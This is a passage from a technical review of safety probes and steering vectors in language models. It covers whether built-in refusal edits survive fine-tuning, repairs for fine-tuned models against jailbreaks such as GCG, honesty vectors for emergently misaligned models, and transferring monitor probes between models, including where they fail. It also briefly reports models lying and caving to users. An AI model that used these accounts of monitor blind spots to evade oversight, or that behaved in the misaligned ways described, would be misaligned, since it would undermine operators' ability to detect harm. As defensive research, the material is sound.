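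Built-in steering is training-free, but it changes the weights, so the operator needs a copy of the original model to undo it. Further training also updates the matrices that contain the edit. Researchers can therefore check separately whether the behaviour and the edit remain afterwards.

### Two edits, five models

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, ran this test on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built one of two edits into each model at a time. One edit suppressed refusal, which matters here only as an easily measured test behaviour, and the other shortened answers.

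They then trained all the weights of each steered model with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, in this case 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers, and a second model trained on human preferences scores them. Neither setup was designed to undo the steering, but about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples are refusals, and the scoring model gives harmful answers low scores.

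The preservation score is the share of the steering effect that remains after training:

$$P = \frac{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{after training}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{steered}}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model refuses. When the steered behaviour is brevity, $R$ is instead the average length of 300 answers. A score of 1 means the whole effect remains, and 0 means the behaviour is back at its original level. A score above 1 means training moved the behaviour further in the steered direction.

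Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 96% of the harmful requests. Steering reduced this to 1%, and after supervised fine-tuning the model refused 51%. The score is (0.96 − 0.51)/(0.96 − 0.01) = 0.45/0.95 = 0.47, so the model lost a little over half of the steering effect. After RLHF it still refused only 1%, which gives a score of 1.

| Model | Refusal edit, supervised | Refusal edit, RLHF | Brevity edit, supervised | Brevity edit, RLHF |
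|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the effect on refusal, and RLHF removed 2%. SOLAR lost less of the effect than its score of −0.04 suggests. When Glass and colleagues trained the unsteered models on the same data, SOLAR's refusal rate rose from 60% to 79%. The steered version ended at 62%, so the edit still made a 17-point difference.

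The brevity scores after supervised fine-tuning are harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how OpenOrca changes the length of an unsteered model's answers. The scores above 1 may only mean that training on OpenOrca shortens answers. After RLHF, answers averaged 59 tokens with the edit and 96 without it, so the edit still worked.

### How refusal returned while the edit stayed

The edit was still almost intact even in models that had started refusing again. Glass and colleagues found that training had moved the edited matrices an average of 0.4% of the way back to their original strength along the steering direction, and less than 2% in every run. Across the 20 runs, this percentage did not correlate significantly with how much of the original behaviour had returned.

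Further training can undo steering without changing the edited weights. Suppose a model refuses whenever two internal signals add up to at least 10. On a harmful request, one signal is 12 and the other is 0, so the model refuses. An edit sets the larger signal to 0, and the model stops refusing. Training on a few refusals then raises the other signal to 11 through different weights. The model refuses again, but the edited signal is still 0. Anyone who inspected only the edited weights would wrongly conclude that the steering still worked.

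Training can add an activation shift that the model lacks by changing weights almost anywhere in it. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that a small change to the weights has roughly the same effect as a shift in the activations, though the approximation may fail for large changes.

Glass and colleagues didn't trace which parts of the models produced the recovered refusals. They suspect that steering along the old direction again would no longer suppress these refusals, but they didn't test this. In the runs where refusal returned, fine-tuning changed the weights along the steering direction by only about 2% of their original size, far too little to reverse the edit, so the edit's near-total survival isn't very surprising. It is more striking that such small changes to the weights can bring back a behaviour that a much larger edit had suppressed.

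### Would an added safeguard last?

The experiment doesn't show how long an added safeguard would last. The models could already refuse requests before the edit, so the roughly 260 refusals in the training data may have been enough to restore that behaviour. Glass and colleagues strengthened only brevity, whereas a safeguard would normally strengthen caution.

The results don't show that supervised fine-tuning weakens steering more than RLHF does. The two setups used different data, as the paper acknowledges. RLHF also ran for fewer than half as many steps, at one tenth the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

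Glass and colleagues argue that steering fades more when the training data opposes the steered behaviour. If so, ordinary instruction data could seriously weaken added caution, because it mostly trains models to answer. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on Alpaca's ordinary instructions weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA fine-tunes of seven chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Fine-tuning on narrower tasks mostly had little effect on refusal, although a set of maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B.

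Fine-tuning on OpenOrca, by contrast, slightly raised the average refusal rate of the unsteered models. Whether an added safeguard lasts through fine-tuning might therefore depend on the instruction dataset. Testing this would require building extra caution into a model and then fine-tuning it on both kinds of data.

### The training method affects steering too

The way a developer trains a model to refuse may also affect how well steering works on it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each answer, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They built a separate refusal vector for each resulting model.

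In all three model families, training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. The directions from plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched and attribute the differences to the training method. But ORPO needed pairs of answers and used a different set of 11,179 prompts, so the data may partly explain its results.

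How much steering reduced accuracy depended mostly on the model family. On Llama, steering towards refusal at a strength of 10 reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions from 28.5–35.5% to 0–4%. On Gemma, accuracy hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues infer that safety and general ability overlap inside Llama. Another possible explanation is that the same strength was a much bigger push for Llama. Joad and colleagues, for example, used a far smaller strength on Llama than on Gemma.

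The training method affected how much safety the steering added. On Gemma, steering at a strength of 20 in the layers where each model's refusal direction was largest reduced the success rate of jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points after training with reasoning, but by only 8 after plain supervised fine-tuning. In the layers with the strongest measured influence on refusal, the reductions were 5.8 and 4.6 points, respectively.

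On Qwen after plain supervised fine-tuning, the choice of layers mattered even more (28.2 points against 10.8). But steering at the more effective layers also destroyed Qwen's accuracy on the knowledge questions, so some of the "safe" replies may have been incoherent. Each model had its own vector, so the study tests whether the method can be repeated, not whether an old vector still works. It does suggest that operators should choose the layers and strength again after changing the training method.

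### Repairing a fine-tuned model's refusals

Steering can also be used to repair a model that fine-tuning has made less safe. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, count more than 30 repair methods of various kinds. They note that researchers typically test each method on its own damaged models with its own judge, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, presented a repair called SPECTRA. It takes the refusal direction $r$ from the original chat model and builds it into the weights of the fine-tuned version. The edit changes a layer's output $h$ to

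$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r \cdot \Pi h)\,r$$

where $\Pi$ is a filter that keeps only the part of $h$ along the directions most active on harmful prompts. The push should therefore be strong on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones. The filter is fairly broad, though, and on the Llama models it kept between half and three quarters of the dimensions.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the repair. GCG searches for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes a model comply, and GPTFuzz repeatedly rewrites known jailbreaks. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of harmless prompts refused.

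| Fine-tuned model | GCG | GPTFuzz | Harmful requests in the model's field | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 31 → 6 | 8.8 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, law | 66 → 43 | 15 → 13 | 17 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, finance | 62 → 47 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, medical | 36 → 0 | 68.6 → 7 | 20 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 66 → 1 | 64.7 → 0 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

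The repair worked very well on Gemma but hardly helped the Llama finance model. The GCG results are fairly strong evidence, because Chhabra and colleagues generated new attack strings against the repaired models. The false-refusal results are weaker evidence, because they come from 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. Harmless questions that sound alarming would be a harder test, and refusal vectors tend to affect those questions.

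The original model's direction worked better than one derived from the fine-tuned model. Chhabra and colleagues compared the two on the medical Llama model, using a simpler version of the repair without the filter. The original direction cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%, while the new one cut it only to 25%. But the original direction had to be applied at a different layer from the one where the researchers had found it in the original model. At that earlier-identified layer, it cut the success rate only to 20%.

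The best layer also shifted in three of the other four models, by as much as ten layers in the medical Gemma. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength and the filter separately for each model. An operator can therefore reuse the old vector but needs a way to test new settings.

Steering doesn't always restore the refusals a model loses in further training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a Llama model that had refused 92% of harmful requests lost much of its refusal after fine-tuning on a small number of examples. The best steering setting brought the rate back only to 37%.

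### An honesty vector that still worked

The best evidence that an added behaviour can outlast further training comes from a vector applied at run time. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty vector for Llama-3.3-70B from 50 scenarios in which the model either admitted a mistake or hid it. They applied the same vector to a version of the model fine-tuned on risky financial data. That fine-tuning had caused emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.

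On MASK, a test of whether a model lies about facts it knows, the fine-tuned model scored 46.2% for honesty, compared with 56.3% for the original. One steering method raised the fine-tuned model's score to 79.4%, and another raised it to 74.6%. In a separate test on the original model, the same methods reached 81.2% and 75.5%, so the vector worked about as well after fine-tuning as before.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning didn't rotate the honesty direction. Their result doesn't support a claim that strong, because a direction can rotate moderately and still be useful, as Tsatsos found with probes. Steering also only partly repaired the model, which still gave misaligned answers 21% to 24% of the time, compared with 41% without steering and 0% for the original model.

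The fixed method scored higher on honesty than the proportional method but also did more damage. Both edit only the tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. The fixed method moves all of them to one target, while the proportional method moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary. With the boundary at 10 and the target at 16, the fixed method moves a token at 9 to 16, while the simplest form of the proportional method moves it to 11. Ordinary text often lies close to the boundary in Llama, so the fixed method makes large, unnecessary changes. On general questions, a judge preferred its answers to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time, compared with 42% for the proportional method.

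Refusal directions can also keep working through later training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to have several refusal directions, which the researchers identified at different stages of training. In the finished models, four to six of these directions each reduced compliance with harmless prompts to below 80% when added alone, but only two or three reduced it to below 10%.

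A steering vector taken from one fine-tuned version of a model can increase misalignment in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested this on two copies of Olmo-3.1-32B, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical copy's own misalignment direction made it less misaligned, but removing the coding copy's direction made it more misaligned. Herbster and colleagues avoided this risk by taking their vector from the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning.

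### Copying the outputs of 17 heads

An operator who still has the original model can copy its activations instead of building a vector. In an exploratory experiment, a researcher ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alongside a version fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. For each prompt, the researcher replaced the outputs of 17 attention heads in the fine-tuned model with those of the same heads in the original. The researcher had chosen these heads by testing which replacements made the model's answers to multiple-choice medical questions safer.

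The table shows how a language model judged the answers to 36 new medical questions.

| Model or repair | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Outputs of 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Copying the heads worked much better than removing a direction, but adding three good examples to the prompt came close to it on safe answers. When the researcher repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original, but only after the researcher loosened a search setting chosen for Qwen. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important head positions recurred in every fine-tune it examined, so a new search might sometimes be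 able to start from known positions.

The results come from a single run, and the judged answers include no comparison with 17 randomly chosen heads. Copying the heads' outputs requires running both models on every prompt. An operator who can do that could use the original model instead, unless the fine-tuned one has a useful skill the original lacks. The experiment can't show whether copying the heads' outputs would preserve such a skill, because the fine-tuned models had learned only to give bad advice.

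## Carrying a signal to a different model

The fourth premise is that someone can carry a signal to another model or rebuild it there. This is easier when the other model is a successor of the first. Tsatsos found that probes fitted to base models kept most of their AUC on distilled and chat versions of the same models. A company that switches to another developer's model faces the harder case of a model from a separate training run.

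### Why a probe can't simply be moved

Separately trained models often differ in width. Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 coordinates per token, for example, and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. Even when the widths match, each training run produces its own coordinate system, so a probe trained on one model shouldn't work on another.

In October 2026, Bakker and Louizos tested whether linear probes transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. They trained the probes on one model and applied them unchanged to the other. The average AUC was 0.497 for detecting unsafe replies and 0.480 for trivia questions, so the probes did no better than guessing.

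Individual trivia results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695. When two models' coordinates are unrelated, a probe can by chance point partly along the useful direction or against it. An operator who tried one probe on one dataset could easily mistake a lucky 0.695 for real transfer. The average was higher (0.639) in a side experiment that asked the models whether their own replies were safe. Most of that came from probes that predicted which letter the model would choose. Probes for the correct answer averaged 0.54.

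### Describing an input by its angles

Relative representations avoid the problem by replacing a model's own coordinates with ones that any model can supply. Moschella and colleagues introduced them in 2023, and Bakker and Louizos use them to carry probes between language models:

1. **Choose anchors.** These are a few hundred example prompts, the same ones in the same order for every model.
2. **Run the anchors through each model** and store their activations. This step needs no labels.
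3. **Measure angles.** For each new input, compute the angle between its activation and each anchor's activation.
4. **Train the probe on the angles** from the first model, then apply it unchanged to the angles from the second.

With anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, an input $x$ becomes the list

$$r(x) = \left[\theta(h(x), h(a_1)), \dots, \theta(h(x), h(a_k))\right], \qquad \theta(u, v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

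The list has $k$ entries whatever the width of the model.

In the four-prompt example, suppose the anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The harmful prompt at (4, 3) makes angles of 37 and 53 degrees with them, and the harmless prompt at (1, 2) makes angles of 63 and 27 degrees. The other harmful prompt is 40 degrees from the first anchor, and the other harmless prompt is 53 degrees from it. A probe that flags any prompt less than 45 degrees from the first anchor therefore classifies all four correctly.

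A quarter turn moves the prompt from (4, 3) to (−3, 4) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The angles between the prompt and the anchors are still 37 and 53 degrees because they all turned together. The same holds for the other prompts, so the probe works unchanged.

Stretching some coordinates more than others changes the angles. If the second model doubles the first coordinate, the harmless prompt at (3, 4) moves to (6, 4), which is 34 degrees from the first anchor, and the probe wrongly flags it. Both harmful prompts are now within 23 degrees of that anchor, so a new cut-off would separate the classes again. The method therefore assumes that two models differ by little more than a rotation and an overall change of scale.

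Carrying a signal to a different model also requires accounting for layers, since layer 20 of one model may not correspond to layer 20 of another. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring angles. Probes that used a single, carefully chosen layer were not consistently better.

### What carried probes kept

The main safety test used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model replied to 1,000 safety-related prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 real user messages from Toxic-chat. Llama Guard labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. The 600 training prompts from each dataset also served as the anchors. The probes were logistic regressions on the angles, averaged over the tokens of the reply.

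Bakker and Louizos treated each model in turn as the new one, which left five probes to choose from. To choose without labels from the new model, they tested each probe on the other four models and picked the one with the best average. They call this calibration, but it selects a probe and doesn't set a threshold.

| AUC | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, trained on the same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
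| Angle probe, trained on the same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Angle probe from another model, average | 0.811 | 0.816 |
| Angle probe from another model, selected | 0.864 | 0.836 |

The share of the above-chance AUC that survives the move is

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{carried}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{own}} - 0.5}$$

On BeaverTails, the carried probe scores 0.364, which is 81% of the 0.449 scored by an angle probe trained on the new model. On Toxic-chat, it scores 0.336 against 0.375, or 90%. Compared with an ordinary probe, which an operator would otherwise build, it scores 78% as high on BeaverTails and 87% as high on Toxic-chat.

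That is a good result for a probe trained without any labels from the model it monitors. But the losses look larger at a fixed false-positive rate. With 10% of safe replies flagged, recall fell from 82.0% to 63.5% on BeaverTails and from 65.9% to 53.0% on Toxic-chat. Few operators could accept that many false alarms, and the paper does not report recall at lower false-positive rates.

The test is also limited because the probes learn to predict Llama Guard's labels, and Llama Guard can already classify text from any model. A probe carried to a new model saves the compute of running Llama Guard on every reply, but it gives the operator no safety information that Llama Guard couldn't provide. Bakker and Louizos don't compare their probes with a lightweight text classifier, which would also work on any model.

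The trivia results are stronger but less relevant to safety. A probe reads the activation just before the model answers a multiple-choice question and predicts which option is correct. When carried to a different model, these probes kept 91% of the above-chance AUC on average. But when a model usually answers correctly, a probe can do well by detecting which option the model is about to choose. Probes that predict the model's choice carried over almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.983.

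The exceptions fit this explanation. On the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8% of questions correctly, and probes transferred from the other five models averaged an AUC of 0.464 on it. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself still worked well. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, transferred probes did better where the model was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Bakker and Louizos conclude that transfer may be less reliable for weak models. The transferred probes may also have been detecting the model's choice rather than the truth.

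### Where carried probes failed

Bakker and Louizos had used all six models to develop and select the probes. They then applied the same probes and selection procedure to models from outside families. They also trained a new angle probe on each outside model to check whether the property was readable there. The last row shows a separate test in mathematics.

| Outside model | Test | Unsafe replies | AUC, own probe | AUC, carried probe (± standard error) |
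|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 1.0% | 0.951 | 0.792 ± 0.030 |
| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 4.8% | 0.856 | 0.630 ± 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 1.5% | 0.852 | 0.575 ± 0.126 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 9.0% | 0.896 | 0.876 ± 0.014 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 11.8% | 0.869 | 0.726 ± 0.114 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 10.3% | 0.731 | 0.669 ± 0.038 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mathematics | – | 0.787 | 0.524 ± 0.005 |

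On BeaverTails, the carried probe kept 37% of the above-chance AUC on Gemma and 21% on GPT-OSS. These figures are very uncertain because the newer models rarely gave unsafe replies. With 200 test prompts in each run, an unsafe-reply rate of 1.5% is three replies. If one of the three dropped from the highest score to the lowest, the AUC would fall by about 0.33.

The small number of unsafe replies doesn't fully explain these results. Probes trained on Gemma and GPT-OSS learned from very few unsafe replies and still reached about 0.85. On Toxic-chat, the carried probe's results on Gemma varied widely even though each run had more than 20 unsafe replies.

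The result is clearer for mathematics, where the probes predict from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer will be correct. Probes carried among four other models had an AUC of 0.780, about the same as probes trained directly on each model. On GPT-OSS, carried probes scored 0.524, close to guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787, or 0.785 with half as many training examples, so the model's activations did contain the information that the carried probes missed.

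Bakker and Louizos note that GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in this test, meaning that different tokens pass through different parts of its network. They can't tell whether that caused the failure. GPT-OSS also reasons at length before it answers, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from the opening of an ordinary solution. The trivia probes worked on GPT-OSS despite both differences.

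Transfer also depended on direction. On BeaverTails, an angle probe carried from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B had an AUC of 0.829, while one carried from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.429. Results were worse when the data changed along with the model. Selected probes trained on BeaverTails scored 0.651 on another model's Toxic-chat replies, and those trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.796 on another model's BeaverTails replies.

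An operator would want to predict such failures without labels. Bakker and Louizos tried several measures of how similarly two models arrange the anchors, but none was reliable. In one test, agreement between the two arrangements correlated at 0.22 with the share kept on BeaverTails and at −0.02 on Toxic-chat. Their method can carry a probe to a new model without labels from that model, but checking whether the probe works there still requires them.

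### Fitting a map between two models

The alternative to shared anchors is to learn how one model's activations correspond to another's. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (November 2026) describes a method that runs 600 ordinary sentences through both models and finds the rotation $R$ that brings the two sets of activations closest together:

$$\min_R \sum_i \lVert R\,h_A(x_i) - h_B(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Each set of activations is first centred on its average. $R$ may rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. If the models have different widths, it must also drop or add dimensions. A probe $w$ from model A then becomes $Rw$ in model B.

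The study covered six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which gives 30 ordered pairs of source and target models. Harmful-request probes transferred to a new model had a typical AUC of 0.97 on XSTest, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on that model. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless XSTest prompts, the transferred probes caught 81% of the unsafe prompts and the new model's own probes caught 86%.

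These probes used the difference of means. Logistic regression probes carried over less well, with an AUC of 0.91. They tend to give weight to directions in which the activations vary little, and those directions matched poorly between models.

The rotation also beat Bakker and Louizos's method, relative representations, by about 0.11 AUC over four tasks, with logistic regression for both. The comparison may be unfair to relative representations because its anchors seem to have been neutral sentences, while Bakker and Louizos took theirs from the task's data.

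Carried probes did more than recognise words. On JBB-Behaviors, a set of harmful and harmless requests, they scored 0.95, while two text classifiers scored 0.76. On 100 harmless prompts with alarming words, the text classifiers raised false alarms on 22% and 43%, and the carried probes raised none. But on documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden instructions, the carried probes scored only 0.72 to 0.76. Probes trained on the new model scored 0.77, and a word-based classifier scored 0.84.

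Carrying a probe makes sense mainly when the original texts are private, deleted or held by another company. If the operator still has the prompts and the labels describe them, running the prompts through the new model and fitting a new probe takes little effort, and the paper recommends doing so whenever possible. A new probe trained on labelled examples from the new model needed at most four of them to match the carried probe on XSTest, and between 19 and 57 on the other three tasks.

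Steering vectors need a different rule from probes unless the map is a pure rotation. Suppose model B's activations are those of model A with the first coordinate doubled. A steering vector is a movement, so (3, 1) becomes (6, 1). A probe has to give the same score as before. The harmful prompt at (4, 3) scored 15 along (3, 1), and it is now at (8, 3), so the probe has to become (1.5, 1). In general, if $M_{A \to B}$ maps A's activations to B's and $M_{B \to A}$ maps them back, then

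$$v_B = M_{A \to B}\,v_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B \to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $w$ is the probe.

Sadeghi and Becker applied these rules to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. For truthfulness and sentiment, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own vector, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases.

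Part of that gap comes from the measures, because AUC can stay near 1 even when the classes become considerably less separated. On the $d'$ scale, the probes kept only 65% to 79% of their separation, though they still did better than the steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases. The steering may have been weaker partly because the maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral ones. By the study's preset criteria, 9 of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive, so the evidence suggests but doesn't establish that steering vectors are harder to carry than probes.

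Other methods learn a more elaborate connection between models. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) fit a map for each pair of models and use it to transfer steering interventions. ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector from *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025), uses one large shared network trained on labelled activations from several models, with a separate linear adapter for each model. Bakker and Louizos point out that both methods have to fit something new for every target model, while their own method only needs to run the anchors through it.

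This difference matters less than it seems, because fitting a rotation on 600 unlabelled sentences takes little effort, and with every method the operator still has to test whether the result works on the new model.

### Predicting how well a new probe will do

Rebuilding the probe is the other way to satisfy the fourth premise. The operator can use the scaling laws that Wu and Wei published in October 2026 to estimate in advance how good the new probe will be and how many labels it will need.

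They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with between 32 and one million labels for each. Their six datasets consist of pairs of examples that share every word except the few that decide the label. They measured the error $E = 1 - \text{AUC}$ and found that, with plenty of labels, it falls steadily as the model gets larger:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For telling true statements from false ones on Qwen2.5, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22, so doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 14%. With $D$ labels, the error is

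$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \left(0.5 - E(N)\right)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where $B$ is 3,400. With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, which is guessing. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches $E(N)$.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, $E(N)$ is 0.098. With 10,000 labels, the fraction is 0.114, so the predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114 = 0.144, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86. The same calculation for a 14-billion-parameter model gives an AUC of about 0.88.

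Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them on the smaller models in a family and predicting the error on the next larger one. The prediction was within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%, while a straight line through the two largest models in the fit was within 0.02 in 54%. The laws can also help choose a type of probe. For Qwen2.5-32B, they predicted that a probe reading every layer would overtake a simpler one at 9,300 labels, and the actual figure was 9,100.

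An error of 0.02 is small for a probe with an AUC of 0.80 but considerable for one at 0.94, where it is a third of the gap to a perfect score. The predictions also cover only held-out examples from the same dataset, not new kinds of input.

This repeats a recipe rather than reusing a signal, because no fitted weights carry over from the small model to the large one. Only the expected performance does, and only within a model family. Doubling a model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 for Ministral-3, so the constants from one family would predict another's error poorly.

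### Do models converge on the same signal?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect signals to carry over. It proposes that as models become more capable, their measures of similarity between inputs converge. If a safety property depends on those similarities, a probe built on them should work on any capable model, and should work better as models improve.

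Bakker and Louizos found direct evidence of such agreement. They took the angles between 600 anchors in two models, hid which anchor was which, and had an algorithm match them using the angles alone. It matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes carried across with these matches had an average AUC of 0.790, close to the 0.832 with the true matches. For models from different families, the algorithm correctly matched only 10.3% of the BeaverTails anchors and 5.3% of the Toxic-chat ones.

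The failures on outside models count against the stronger claim that transfer improves with capability. Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B are larger than any of the six models that supplied the safety probes, yet the probes did worse on them. The comparison is rough because these two models differ from the six in more than capability, but it doesn't support the hope that transferred probes will be more reliable on newer models.

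A map that matches two models' activations more closely overall can still carry probes less well, because the match may be worse along the directions a probe uses. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, 97% of the variation in activations on neutral text lay along a quarter of the directions, but about 40% of a mathematics probe and 20% of a truthfulness probe lay along the rest. A map that can stretch activations as well as rotate them can reduce its average error by shrinking those remaining directions, which damages the probe. A rotation can't cause this damage within the space it covers because it doesn't shrink any direction there.

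A probe can transfer successfully even if the two models do not share a direction. For the mathematics task in the same study, the carried probe kept about 95% of the above-chance AUC, although its cosine similarity with the new model's own probe was only 0.13. Different directions can evidently give similar rankings on one test set, but they may rank other inputs differently.

Even perfect convergence in how models represent prompts wouldn't be enough to transfer probes for a model's behaviour. The study also transferred probes that predict whether a model will abandon its answer to agree with the user. The AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 with the difference of means and from 0.82 to 0.62 with logistic regression, partly because the models gave in on different prompts. When the user pushed against the model's answer, the models' agreement on whether to give in was only 0.26, where 0 is chance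 and 1 is complete agreement. A probe that perfectly predicted when the first model would give in would therefore still be wrong about many of the second model's answers.

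## What validation should come before reliance

Researchers have found no reliable way to predict, without labels, whether a probe will work on a new model, so an operator has to test it on labelled examples. The other premises need tests too. Duan and Tsatsos have each published advice on parts of this testing, such as when to retest a probe and what to compare it with. The rest of the validation scheme is a proposal based on the failures researchers have found so far.

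### A test for each premise

The operator should first write down the lowest recall and the highest false-positive rate the system can tolerate. Otherwise, almost any result can count as a success afterwards.

| Premise | Test | Supported if | Defeated if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal tracks harm, not wording | Compare the probe with a text-only classifier on data from a new source, then rewrite the prompts | The probe has clearly higher recall at the same false-positive rate, and its verdicts follow the harm | The text classifier does as well, or the verdicts follow the phrasing |
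| It holds on new inputs | Keep the threshold fixed and score each kind of prompt separately | Every kind stays within the limits | Any kind falls outside them |
| It survives changes to the weights | Run the old probe and threshold on the changed model | Both rates stay within the limits | Either rate falls outside them |
| It works on another model | Test the carried or rebuilt probe on labelled examples from that model | Both rates stay within the limits | Either rate falls outside them |
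| Steering does what it should and no harm elsewhere | Score written replies, over-refusal and other abilities | Behaviour improves and every loss is demonstrably small | A random vector does as well, or a loss exceeds the allowance |

For the wording test, Tsatsos advises running a text-only baseline alongside every probe, on the same test data and on at least one dataset from outside the probe's training. The operator can also rewrite prompts to check something the baseline can't. One rewrite changes the harm but keeps the phrasing, such as turning a request for a bomb into a request for bread, and another rewords the prompt without changing the harm.

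Scoring each kind of prompt separately matters because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind. If one attack in twenty is long, a probe that catches 90% of short attacks and no long ones still has an overall recall of 85.5%. Tsatsos also recommends recalibrating the threshold on each new dataset and measuring false positives on the operator's own data.

After a change to the weights, the operator should measure recall as well as AUC, because recall can fall substantially while AUC barely changes. The table gives Duan's median changes for each monitor across all updates, with recall measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

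| Monitor | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Privacy | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Refusal-compliance | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

These recall figures are rough because each test set held at most about 150 harmless examples, so one or two examples determine where a 1% threshold falls. Duan also seems to have reset the threshold after each update, so an operator who keeps the old threshold could see larger changes.

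On a different model, a probe that stays within the limits may still not be worth using if a text-based guard does as well.

### Tests for steering

A steering vector should be tested by scoring what the model writes, because Bajwa and Poesio's vectors changed the model's verdicts about a conversation much more than they changed its replies. The operator should also count the prompts on which steering pushes the wrong way, since Braun found that this happened on about a third of questions. Comparing the vector with a random one of the same length shows how much of the improvement any push would have produced.

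Tests for over-refusal should use harmless questions that sound alarming, such as those in XSTest or OR-Bench. Ordinary instructions are too easy, because a model can become much more cautious and still answer all of them.

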